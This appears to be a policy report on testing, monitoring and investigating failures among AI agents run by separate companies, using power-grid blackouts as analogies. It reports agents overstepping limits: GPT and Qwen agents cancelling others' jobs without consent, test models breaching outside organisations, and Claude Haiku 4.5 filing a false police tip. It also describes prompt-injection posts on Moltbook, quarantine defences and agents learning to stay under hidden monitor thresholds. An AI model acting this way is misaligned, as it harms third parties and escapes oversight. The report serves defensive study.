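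Competition law matters most when the operators are rivals. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing software, although the programs could not communicate directly. A monitoring scheme that circulated current prices could make it easier for rivals to keep prices high. US antitrust agencies once treated some data exchanges as safe if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, none of which supplied more than a quarter of the data. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, and three-month-old data would be useless for live monitoring anyway. Counts of failed handoffs are much less sensitive than prices, but rivals should still get legal advice, send the counts to an independent monitor and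 receive only totals.

A monitor that raises many false alarms can be worse than no monitor. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) gives the example of rail operators who missed genuine warnings among many false ones. If a monitor tracks 100 independent statistics, and each crosses its threshold by chance on one day in 500, the monitor will raise a false alarm about every five days. Agent operators could investigate only when a statistic stays above its threshold for two days, which would remove most chance alarms but delay the response to real faults. That trade-off seems worthwhile for less urgent problems, such as a slow increase in late deliveries.

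A correct alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. In 2011 the western reliability coordinator had the authority to give instructions but issued none during the cascade. It had four people on duty in two offices, covering 53 transmission operators and 37 balancing authorities. Alarms came in faster than staff could rank them, and one person whose job was to study what might fail next had to help answer the telephone. A monitor of agents will usually have less authority than that coordinator, so the operators should decide in advance whom it will contact and what the people contacted must do. On the day with 60 unusual events, for instance, each operator could be required to examine its own three and report by evening whether they had a common cause.

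## Testing the joined system and stopping a failure from spreading

Monitoring detects a failure that has already begun. Operators can find some failures earlier by running their agents together and breaking something on purpose.

Testing each agent alone, however thoroughly, cannot show that the joined system is safe. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a system unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. It constructs two numbered families of agents. Each agent is safe on every input when it runs alone, but is unsafe when joined with the agent of the same number in the other family. With 100 agents in each family, only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs would be dangerous, so a few random tests would probably miss them. The proof does not show that such pairs are common.

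Ordinary agents fail together for more mundane reasons. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for a whole group with a team in which each person had a separate agent, using requests that current models can handle individually. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

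Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so the group's score didn't reveal it. Adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value raised the scores of teams of four and eight above the single agent's. The low scores therefore seem to come partly from nobody being responsible for deciding whose job should go first.

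### Turning the N-1 criterion into a test

Suppose the café chain's cup orders now involve five agents, one each for the chain, the manufacturer, the marketplace, the payment provider and the haulier. The operators can apply the N-1 criterion as follows:

1. Each operator writes down the limits that must hold whatever happens to the others, such as the most it will spend, what it keeps confidential and how long it can wait for an answer.
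2. The operators run the order several times without a fault, to learn how often it goes wrong anyway.
3. They introduce one fault at one agent. They remove the agent, delay its messages or corrupt what it sends.
4. They confirm that the fault took effect, then check every other operator's limits.
5. They restore the agent and move on to the next fault.

With five agents and three types of fault, there are 5 × 3 = 15 single-fault runs. Five agents form 10 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of faults, which gives 90 double-fault runs. Ten agents would need 30 single-fault runs and 405 double-fault runs. Most groups should start with the single faults and add the pairs that seem most likely to occur together.

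Some faults hit several agents at once. If losing one element of the grid automatically disconnects others, grid planners have to remove them all in the same study. Similarly, if three of the five agents depend on one company's model, an outage or a faulty update there affects all three. Testing those three together with each type of fault adds three runs, for a total of 18.

Operators need the check in step 4 because a run may end before the fault reaches its target. Without the check, that run could be mistaken for one that withstood the fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 29,000 runs, recorded faults that never reached their target as a separate category.

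Corrupted messages deserve the most attention, because agents often carry on as if nothing were wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of failures with complete detection records gave no immediate sign of trouble. When part of a message was missing, the figure was 76.2%. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern in single agents, which on average passed about 92% of tests in which a tool malfunctioned, but only about 48% of those in which a tool returned bad data.

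A short delay can also slow a system by much more than its own length. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes delaying one message by one second in ChatDev, a system of agents that write software. This lengthened runs by an average of 59 seconds but a median of only 6.6 seconds, so a few runs must have slowed down far more than the rest. In a simple two-agent system, the same delay added about 1.3 seconds.

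### What counts as a pass

Under the N-1 criterion, a system passes if losing one element doesn't start a cascade. By the same standard, the joined system can pass even if the order fails, provided the other operators stay within their limits and learn of the problem in time to act.

| Fault | Example | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | The payment provider's agent stops responding | The manufacturer holds the order and tells the chain why | The manufacturer makes cups that nobody has paid for |
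| Delay | The haulier confirms three hours late | The manufacturer waits until the agreed deadline, then alerts a person | The manufacturer's agent books a second haulier and has to pay both |
| Corrupt | The chain's agent orders 100,000 cups instead of 10,000 | The marketplace checks the chain's spending limit and blocks the order | The manufacturer buys cardboard for 100,000 cups |

Advice for systems inside one company needs some adjustment when the agents belong to several. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the response developers should expect to each fault. For example, when an agent crashes, a controlling agent should give its task to another. Five companies have no such controlling agent, and the haulier cannot take over the payment provider's work, so the realistic aim is for the other companies' agents to stop safely.

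Tests should also produce a separate result for each operator. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue for judging every agent against the interests of its own principal. An average across operators would hide a case in which four companies are unharmed because the fifth bears the whole loss.

One run of each test is not enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same situation. If a fault causes harm in one run out of ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time. Twenty runs, the usual number in *Worse Together*, will still miss it about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports 15 to 25 faulted runs for each task, and 8 to 13 runs without a fault for comparison.

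When *n* runs produce no failure, operators can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Twenty failure-free runs therefore allow a failure rate of almost 14%. It takes 59 failure-free runs to get below 5%, and 299 to get below 1%. Running all 15 single-fault tests 59 times means 885 runs, and the 90 double-fault tests would need another 5,310. Operators can save effort by running the tests that involve payments 299 times and the harmless ones 20 times. They must also repeat the tests whenever a model or its instructions change, because the earlier results came from a different system.

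### Where to run the tests

In a joint evaluation, several operators run their agents together in a shared test environment, with imitation money and goods. This is the most convincing option before deployment, because the agents are the real ones and a failure harms nobody, but it is expensive. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of agents, and that agents adapt to each other, so some failures appear only after many rounds. A company may also be reluctant to let a trading partner study how its agent bargains. An operator could enter a more cautious agent than the one it deploys, so the participants should record which version they tested.

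If the real counterparties are unavailable or unknown, an operator can simulate them. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible counterparties, which may include copies of the operator's own agent. The results depend on how well the operator guesses what other companies' agents will do. A copy of the café chain's agent, for example, would also take "delivery" to mean arrival at the shops, so the test would not reproduce the original cup failure. Operators should therefore run simulated counterparties on different models and have them use some terms differently.

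Staged live deployment starts with a few small, reversible orders and raises the limits as the agents prove reliable. It exposes the agents to real counterparties, but customers bear the consequences of any failure, and rare faults may not show up. If a fault affects one order in 1,000, a trial of 200 orders has an 82% chance of missing it. A small trial also cannot show what happens when hundreds of agents react to the same event. It makes sense to begin with simulations, hold joint evaluations for the boundaries where a failure would be expensive, and then go live in stages.

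Reid and colleagues describe two exercises that come close to a joint evaluation. One is the AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, where agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked an agent running Claude to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error from spreading. But one organisation operated all the agents, so the exercise could not test what happens when nobody can see the whole exchange.

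The other exercise, a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, did involve separate organisations. Thirteen banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The trial shows that competitors will join a shared exercise if they can keep their data private, but it did not test agents dealing with each other. Reid and colleagues also cite work on shared test arenas for agents, including a programme at the British research agency ARIA.

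### Limiting the damage

Testing will miss some failures, and some counterparties will be hostile, as they were on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report*, examined 19,802 posts from about 72 hours in January 2026. They found 506 posts (2.6%) with embedded instructions meant to manipulate agents that read them, including 60 from one account. The figure does not measure how many agents obeyed. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, told Fortune (2026) that the agents' conversations were mostly performative and partly faked. Although Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of how business agents behave, it gives good reason to expect that an agent reading public text will encounter harmful instructions.

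Operators can quarantine incoming messages. A separate agent with no tools or permissions reads each message and passes on only what the main agent needs, such as a price and a date. If an instruction in the message takes control of the reading agent, that agent still cannot spend money or contact anyone. The main agent should then work from the version that the reading agent checked, because the original may change. Moltbook at one point let people edit existing posts without logging in, according to Reid and colleagues. Quarantine does not protect against a false price or date, because it looks the same as a true one.

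Spending and rate limits reduce the harm an agent can do before anyone notices. Suppose a faulty purchasing agent places 30 orders an hour at $2,000 each, and its operator notices after four hours. A limit of $2,000 per order would not block any of these orders, so the operator would have committed $240,000. A total limit of $10,000 an hour would cut that to $40,000, and a limit of $20,000 a day would cut it to $20,000.

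A platform should apply its limits to operators as well as to individual agents. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but SecurityWeek reports that only 17,000 people had deployed them, an average of about 88 each. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one operator can cheaply run many agents and deny owning them. Per-operator limits therefore work only if the platform knows who runs each agent.

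A delay before a commitment takes effect helps only if it is longer than the time it takes to notice a problem. A ten-minute pause is of little use if staff review orders once a day. Delaying the final commitment is better than delaying every message, since the ChatDev result suggests that small delays between agents can add up to a large one. The commitment step can also include checks. In *Worse Together*, a platform check that made agents read their peers' messages before committing was among the measures that improved results.

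A circuit breaker pauses activity automatically when some measure, such as the number of cancelled orders, crosses a threshold. Reid and colleagues recommend several levels, from slowing agents down to stopping the whole system. They also advise hiding the thresholds so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. But other operators may need to know such settings. In 2011, the Imperial Irrigation District's neighbours needed to know its relay settings and did not. Operators could withhold the exact threshold from the agents but tell each other's staff what the breaker will stop and how to restart it.

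Disconnecting an agent entirely is the last resort. The operator also has to stop any helper agents the disconnected agent started, because they may otherwise keep running. Disconnection does not cancel orders the agent has already accepted, so somebody has to take responsibility for those.

### When a safeguard spreads the failure

An automatic stop can spread a failure to other companies. During the 2011 blackout, power shifted from the failed Arizona line onto other routes, until a group of five lines south of the San Onofre nuclear plant carried all the power flowing into San Diego and parts of Arizona and Mexico. When the load became excessive, an automatic scheme at the plant separated San Diego from the grid to the north, as designed. San Diego and Baja California went dark, and San Onofre's two reactors shut down. San Diego's utility lost 4,293 megawatts of demand, and the utility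 to the north needed 87 hours to restore the generation it had lost.

The scheme may have protected the northern grid from a worse overload. But investigators found that the companies had not properly studied or coordinated the effects of their protection systems, so they were unprepared for how this one would affect everyone else.

Agent operators should therefore test how every automatic stop affects the other agents, just as they test a fault. If each of the five agents in the cup order has one automatic stop, "stop" becomes a fourth type of fault. Single-fault runs rise from 15 to 20, and double-fault runs from 90 to 160. The double-fault runs matter more than usual, because a stop normally happens when something else has already gone wrong.

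Safeguards can spread a failure even when each one works as intended. Suppose a faulty update causes one seller's agent on the marketplace to request three payments twice. The payment provider's circuit breaker freezes all payments from the marketplace, including those for 400 legitimate orders. The other sellers' agents, which cancel any order left unpaid for two hours, then cancel all 400. The buyers' agents all look for new suppliers at the same time, and those suppliers' rate limits block most of them.

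A joint test of the circuit breaker would have revealed this before any customer was affected. The payment provider could then change the breaker to freeze only the faulty seller. It could also send the other sellers a "payment paused" message that stops their two-hour clocks.

### How closely to connect

Research on complex systems partly supports having as few connections as possible to limit the spread of failures. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) expect AI systems with few connections to pose less severe risks. They explain how damage to a few parts of one network can spread through others that depend on it. For instance, a power cut can disable internet equipment, and the loss of the internet can cause further power cuts.

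But connections can also absorb a failure. Suppose five suppliers can each handle 100 orders a day and normally receive 80. If one fails and the other four share its orders equally, each takes on 20 more and reaches its capacity without exceeding it. If they normally receive 85, each of the four ends up with about 106. If a supplier fails whenever it exceeds its capacity, those four fail too, and all 425 orders are lost. Without the connections, only the first supplier's 85 orders would have been lost.

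If *n* suppliers each have capacity *C*, they can absorb the loss of one as long as each normally carries no more than *C*(*n* − 1)/*n*. With a capacity of 100, that limit is 80 for five suppliers and 90 for ten, so a larger group can safely run closer to capacity. The limit assumes that the failed supplier's orders are spread evenly among the others. If one of the five failed and its 80 orders went to only two of the others, each of those two would have 120 and fail.

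Experiments with agents also show both effects. Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of arranging agents in a workflow. When agents worked in sequence or in a hierarchy, only about 3% of runs with communication faults succeeded. In a flatter arrangement, 53% succeeded, mainly because agents that missed some evidence could get it by another route. The second route did not help when the same fault affected both routes. These agents were all in one workflow, so the percentages may not apply to agents run by separate companies.

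More communication did not always help in *Worse Together*. In the shared-budget task, removing the message channel cut the Opus 5 teams' result from 30% to 7%. In another task, agents with access to shared patient notes tried to book urgent patients into a full clinic. The Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them.

Connections also help systems recover. After the 2011 blackout, every affected company could restart using power from its own system or a neighbour's, so none had to rebuild its grid from a complete shutdown.

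The most important thing about a connection is whether it gives an operator an alternative or only another thing to depend on. A second cup supplier on the same marketplace would be little help to the café chain if the payment provider froze that marketplace. A supplier that the chain can reach and pay by another route would be more useful, especially if its agent runs on a different model. The chain should occasionally place a small order with that supplier to check that the arrangement still works.

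## Reconstructing a failure and sharing incident data

Some failures will get past the tests and automatic stops, and someone will then have to work out what happened from records that belong to different companies. Blackout investigators have done this repeatedly. Their hardest problems were getting the records and putting them in order, and agent operators can prepare for both.

### One sequence of events from many companies

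Five days after the 2003 blackout, US investigators began interviewing control-room staff. NERC then directed the reliability coordinators to collect alarm logs, fault recordings, transcripts and details of automatic disconnections from the grid operators under them. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, everything went into one database, so a company that had given an item to either NERC or the US Department of Energy did not have to send it to the other. The database grew to more than 10,000 files. The investigators signed confidentiality agreements because the files contained sensitive information about every company involved.

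The blackout consisted of more than 800 events, such as a line or a generator disconnecting, and most of them happened within six minutes. Many records had timestamps, but the companies had stamped them in different ways and some clocks did not match the national standard, so checking the times became a large task. The Task Force published a first timeline after about a month and deliberately left out causes and fault. Investigators later corrected the sequence as equipment owners sent more data and simulations exposed errors in the first reports.

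The investigators of the 2011 blackout had more accurate timestamps. NASPI's *Pacific Southwest Disturbance* (2012), a presentation to a North American group that works on synchronised grid measurements, describes their database. Each entry held the time a company reported and the time the team verified. The team reviewed the entries together, asking what caused each event, whether the data supported that cause and whether the order made sense. With satellite-timed data from phasor measurement units, they verified the whole sequence in six days of meetings. The 2011 cascade also had far fewer events, roughly 30 major and 50 minor.

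The order of events doesn't establish what caused what. In 2003 a team of about 40 people built a computer model of the power grid and checked it against measurements from selected moments on the afternoon of the blackout. They then changed one condition at a time and found, for example, that operators could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before a particular line failed.

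The Task Force also used a counterfactual test for root causes and dropped any proposed cause if the event could have happened without it. It counted a failure to act as a root cause only if the action was feasible and the party had a responsibility to take it. This kind of investigation therefore depends on someone having assigned the duties beforehand. In the original cup order, investigators could establish that neither company checked what "delivery" meant, but not which company should have.

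Many power plant owners gave little information about why their generators had disconnected, and the Task Force doubted that anyone would ever fully explain it. The Department of Energy had legal power to demand records, but the Canadian investigators did not and relied on voluntary disclosure.

### Requiring the recorders in advance

The Task Force recommended that grid companies install recorders with synchronised clocks. NERC's board adopted the version of standard PRC-002 that carries out this recommendation in November 2014, more than ten years later.

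PRC-002 covers three kinds of recording: the moments when circuit breakers open and close, the voltages and currents during a fault, and the slower swings that follow a disturbance. The clocks for all three must be within two milliseconds of universal time. Companies must keep the data retrievable for ten days and supply it in standard file formats within 30 days of a request.

The standard also specifies who decides where to record. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-002-5* (2023) explains that reliability coordinators choose the places for recording slow swings because they have the widest view of the grid. Transmission owners choose the places for the other two kinds of recording. Equipment owners must then make sure the data exist. A marketplace for agents could likewise choose which handoffs need a full record and leave each operator to keep its own part.

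Keeping logs for ten days is enough on the grid because people notice a blackout immediately, but that would be far too short a period for the cup order. The chain found out only when its shops had no cups on 1 June. If the agents made the deal in mid-May, a ten-day log would no longer have included it by then. Operators should keep records for longer than their slowest failures take to become apparent. The EU's AI Act requires at least six months for the logs of systems it classes as high-risk, which is a more sensible starting point for commercial orders.

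### What was missing after the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, gives the main sequence. Granada lost 355 megawatts of generation at 12:32:57, Badajoz lost 727 megawatts at 12:33:16, and five provinces lost a combined 928 megawatts one second later. Each loss helped push up the voltage, and the higher voltage disconnected more generators. The panel's coordinator put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). To explain the last two seconds, investigators needed records from many companies, timestamped by clocks that agreed to a fraction of a second.

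European law requires an expert panel to investigate a blackout as large as the one in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists 49 panel members, led by experts from unaffected grid operators in Austria and Hungary. The Spanish and Portuguese grid operators also had experts on the panel. Some people objected to such arrangements, and ENTSO-E replied in its *Response to ICSM public consultation comments* (2025) that nobody else could replicate the affected companies' knowledge of their own systems. Agent operators could investigate shared failures the same way, with a neutral chair and an engineer from each side.

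A month after the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025, the panel investigating it still lacked data from Spanish companies. ENTSO-E wrote to the responsible minister (*Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2025), passing on a complaint from Red Eléctrica, Spain's transmission grid operator, that generating companies and local distribution companies were reluctant to share their records and cited legal duties of confidentiality. ENTSO-E promised to keep the data confidential and use them only for the investigation, and asked the minister to help.

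By mid-July everyone had sent some data, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). In August ENTSO-E still said that trouble getting good data from several of these companies had delayed its original schedule. The factual report came out in October and drew on more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

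Even the final report, published in March 2026 after nearly eleven months, has gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the passages that describe them. The panel could not identify why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. It could not always establish the exact order of events, because some clocks were not accurate enough. It also had to estimate how much generation had disconnected in parts of the system that the transmission grid operator could not observe. ECO News adds that the Portuguese and French grid operators delivered their data on time, so the difficulty was not an inevitable result of involving many companies.

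Companies eventually handed over the records they had been slow to share, under official pressure, but some recordings had never been made. A contract clause promising cooperation after an incident is therefore of little use to agent operators unless another clause specifies what each side records.

### Reconstructing an exchange between agents

For agents, the work has five steps:

1. **Preserve.** Whoever suspects a failure first sends the other side the order's identifiers, and both stop deleting. They save the messages, the agents' instructions and memory, the model versions and settings, the results from tools, and any human approvals.
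2. **Align.** They work out the difference between their clocks.
3. **Join.** They put both logs into one sequence and mark each entry as confirmed by one side or by both.
4. **Replay.** They run the exchange again without changing anything, to see how often it fails.
5. **Test counterfactuals.** They change one thing at a time and run it again.

A request and its reply are enough to align two clocks. Suppose the chain's agent sends a request at 10:00:00.0 by its own clock and logs the reply at 10:00:02.4. In the manufacturer's log, the request arrives at 10:00:03.2 and the reply leaves at 10:00:05.2. If the clocks agreed, the request would have taken 3.2 seconds and the reply −2.8 seconds, which is impossible. Half the difference between those figures, 3.0 seconds, is an estimate of how far the manufacturer's clock runs ahead. The chain's agent waited 2.4 seconds for the reply, and 2.0 of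 those passed between the request's arrival and the reply's departure, so the two messages spent 0.4 seconds in transit. The estimate can therefore be wrong by at most 0.2 seconds, as long as neither clock drifts during the exchange.

A three-second difference between two companies' clocks could decide a dispute. If the chain's log shows a cancellation at 14:00:01 and the manufacturer's shows an acceptance at 14:00:03, the cancellation seems to have come first. But if the manufacturer's clock is three seconds ahead of the chain's, the acceptance came first, by about one second.

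Joining the two sides' logs will often explain the failure, as it would for the cup order, where "delivery" had two meanings. Reid and colleagues propose signing log segments, which would also show whether either side had altered its logs afterwards.

Replay is worth doing when the joined log leaves several possible causes. Suppose the two companies rerun the cup order 20 times without changes, and the cups are late in 18 runs. When the chain's agent instead asks for arrival at the shops by 1 June, the cups are late in 3 of 20 runs. The failure rate has dropped by 75 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, so the wording clearly mattered. When the companies replace the chain's model with a newer one, the cups are late in 17 runs, so the choice of model probably did not matter much.

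Finally, they restore the original request but make the manufacturer's agent state what its date refers to, and the cups are late in only 2 runs. Either company could have prevented the failure, but the counterfactuals cannot show which one should have, because that depends on which company had the duty to do so.

### How well software finds the agent at fault

Reading long logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that started most of this work. The benchmark contains failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Human experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure.

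The benchmark defines the responsible step as the one with the earliest decisive error. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*(*i*, *t*) be the same run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected. An error is decisive if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*(*i*, *t*)) = 0, meaning that correcting this action alone would have made the run succeed.

The researchers had a language model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly split it in two and pick the half it judged more likely to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred. Some methods did worse than guessing.

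Later methods did better by imitating an investigation. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) has a model infer a hidden cause, propose a corrected action and predict what would have followed. On the same benchmark, it found the right step in 47% of the logs from automatically generated systems and 29% of those from systems people had designed. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failures created by planting faults and by replaying runs with corrections, and this model beat much larger general-purpose ones. Microsoft's *AgentRx* (2026) derives explicit constraints that a run should satisfy, checks every step against them and gives the violations to a model that picks the critical step. On 115 failed runs across three kinds of task, it located that step more accurately than earlier methods.

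The 2025 percentages come from models that are now well behind the best, so they are a poor guide to what current models could achieve. A bigger problem for operators is that the methods work from a complete log, and after a failure at a boundary, an operator would first have to obtain the other operator's part of it.

The benchmark's definition also suits a team with one owner better than it suits two companies. A developer repairing a system can reasonably start with the earliest error, but between companies, whoever wrote first would tend to be blamed under this rule. In the cup order, the chain's agent would be blamed because the ambiguous request came before the ambiguous quote. Operators could use these tools to produce a shortlist of steps, test those steps by replay, and rely on the agreement between them to decide who is responsible.

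### Replaying a counterparty that is closed or has changed

The grid investigators could simulate every company's equipment because all of it obeys the same unchanging physical laws. They could also check the simulation against thousands of measurements. But an agent operator that wants to replay an exchange may not have access to the other side's model, instructions or tools. Even if the other operator cooperates, it may have rewritten the instructions since the exchange, or its vendor may have withdrawn the model version.

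One way around this is to play back the counterparty's recorded replies, but this works only until the replayed agent writes something different from the original. If the chain's agent now asks for arrival at the shops, the recorded reply "1 June confirmed" was written in response to a different request.

Operators can also use a different model as a stand-in for the counterparty. They can check the stand-in by replaying the original exchange, but they have only one real run to compare it with. If the failure recurs in 2 runs out of 20, the original failure may have been bad luck, or the stand-in may behave differently from the agent it replaces. Operators cannot tell which from the replays alone.

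The most reliable option is for the counterparty to run its own saved agent on agreed messages and return only the replies. This keeps its instructions secret, but the other side has to trust that it ran the right version. If the two companies lack that trust, a neutral laboratory could hold the saved versions. Operators that use open-weight models can keep an exact copy of the model. Others need their vendor to promise that the version will stay available for as long as they keep their logs.

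A reconstruction may end with two possible causes. The Task Force and ENTSO-E both published useful recommendations without explaining every disconnected generator. Agent operators can similarly fix a form or a definition before they have explained everything else about a failure.

### How grid companies report and learn

NERC's standard EOP-004 requires companies to report certain events, such as damage to a facility, physical threats, and large losses of generation or customer demand. The deadline is 24 hours after the company recognises that an event meets the threshold, or the end of the next business day if that is later. ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting*, a page from one of the regional bodies that work under NERC, also says that a company may submit the form it sends to the Department of Energy instead of a separate NERC form. Companies report cyber incidents separately,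 to a centre that shares security information across the electricity industry.

The report is short and mainly serves as an alert. Companies learn from the event through NERC's event analysis programme, which ReliabilityFirst encourages them to join. A company describes what happened and why, staff from the regional body and NERC review the account, and NERC publishes useful lessons without naming the company. A grid operator in another state can then check whether it has the same faulty alarm setting.

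Coordinators must still send their neighbours the warning that IRO-014 requires, long before anyone writes a report. Agent operators need both the warning and the report, because a regulator that hears of a duplicated payment two weeks later cannot stop the next one.

### What the rules for AI require

No comparable rule for AI was written for incidents involving two operators. The broadest of the existing AI rules is Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market. It normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that only uses the system must inform the provider and the authority. Until the provider has informed the authority,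 it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

Article 73 formally applied from August 2026, but only to high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed the main duties for those systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the article should have little practical effect before then. An agent that buys paper cups will probably never be high-risk, since the category covers uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. Separately, Article 55 already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

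California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers only harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage), deaths or injuries after a loss of control or tampering with a model's weights, and certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer. It does not require two ordinary companies to report that their agents ruined each other's orders.

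The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework in February 2025 so that governments can compare incident reports. It lists 29 items of information about an incident, and anyone who adopts it must provide seven of them. The framework doesn't oblige anyone to report. In the Paris Call of November 2026, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

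| Scheme | Who must report | A failure between two operators | Is the counterparty told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's EOP-004 | Each registered company that meets a threshold | Each company reports its own part | Through a separate duty in IRO-014 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system | Covered if the harm is serious, but no joint report | Not required |
| SB 53 | The developer of a very large model | Covered only above a very high threshold | Not required |
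| OECD framework | Nobody | A reporter can describe it | Not required |
| Paris Call | The signatories, as a voluntary promise | No special provision for it | Only if somebody chooses to share the alert |

The last column shows the most serious gap. Under all the AI schemes, a company could meet all its reporting duties while its trading partner kept using the same faulty data. Legislatures can require companies to warn their partners. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires a company that handles personal data on behalf of another to tell that company about a breach without undue delay.

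### Who told whom in 2026

Several AI developers had to decide in 2026 whom to tell after an incident. These cases involved one agent and an outside system rather than two agents, so they provide evidence about disclosure but little about how agents misunderstand each other.

Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the open internet during tests and breached other organisations. OpenAI's models breached a system belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Testers working for the British government reported another case,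 which is not among the four. Meta confirmed an incident in August (CNN), and Google confirmed one involving three companies in September (The Indian Express).

An affected organisation sees unexpected activity but may not know that it came from a test of an AI model. The developer has the log needed to explain it, but has to notice the problem before it can tell anyone. One remedy, suggested by the British case, is to have someone other than the developer watch the test.

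The clearest example of delay began in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

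For those two months, the police and Anthropic each had only part of the record. The police had a tip with no sign that software had written it, and Anthropic had a log of an agent filling in a form. A deadline like the one in EOP-004 would have helped only after somebody at Anthropic noticed the event, because its 24 hours start when the company recognises it. Shortening the delay before that point requires regular checks of what agents have sent to outside systems. A label on the tip identifying the agent and giving a contact address would have let the police ask about it on the first day.

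The reporting laws would have done little here. A false tip in a spam folder falls far below SB 53's thresholds. The four earlier incidents probably fall short too, since Anthropic mentions no deaths or injuries in its account and found no attempt at concealment. The developers therefore disclosed much more than SB 53 seems to require. That is to their credit, but it also means the affected organisations depended on the developers' goodwill.

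### A minimum joint incident record

Operators do not have to wait for a law to agree on a shared record. It should be short enough that people fill it in for small failures, and it should contain what an investigator would otherwise have to request from two companies. For the original cup order, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the cup order |
|---|---|
| Shared identifiers | The order number and the trace identifier in both logs |
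| Parties | The chain, the manufacturer, a contact person at each, and the customer whose order slipped |
| Agents | Each agent's operator, model version and version of its instructions |
| Times | Deal on 18 May, harm and discovery on 1 June, counterparty told on 2 June; manufacturer's clock 3 seconds ahead |
| Handoffs | Request, quote and acceptance, all confirmed by both logs |
| Duty and owner | Checking the meaning of "delivery"; no owner |
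| Effects | Cups four days late, a wasted rush premium and another customer's order delayed |
| Records kept | Both message logs until 1 December; no copy of the manufacturer's agent's memory |
| Tests | Late in 18 of 20 unchanged replays, and in 3 of 20 when the request specified arrival |
| Disagreements | The manufacturer maintains that "delivery" had its usual meaning in the trade |
| Notices and repairs | Marketplace told on 3 June; the order form now asks for a delivery term and a place |

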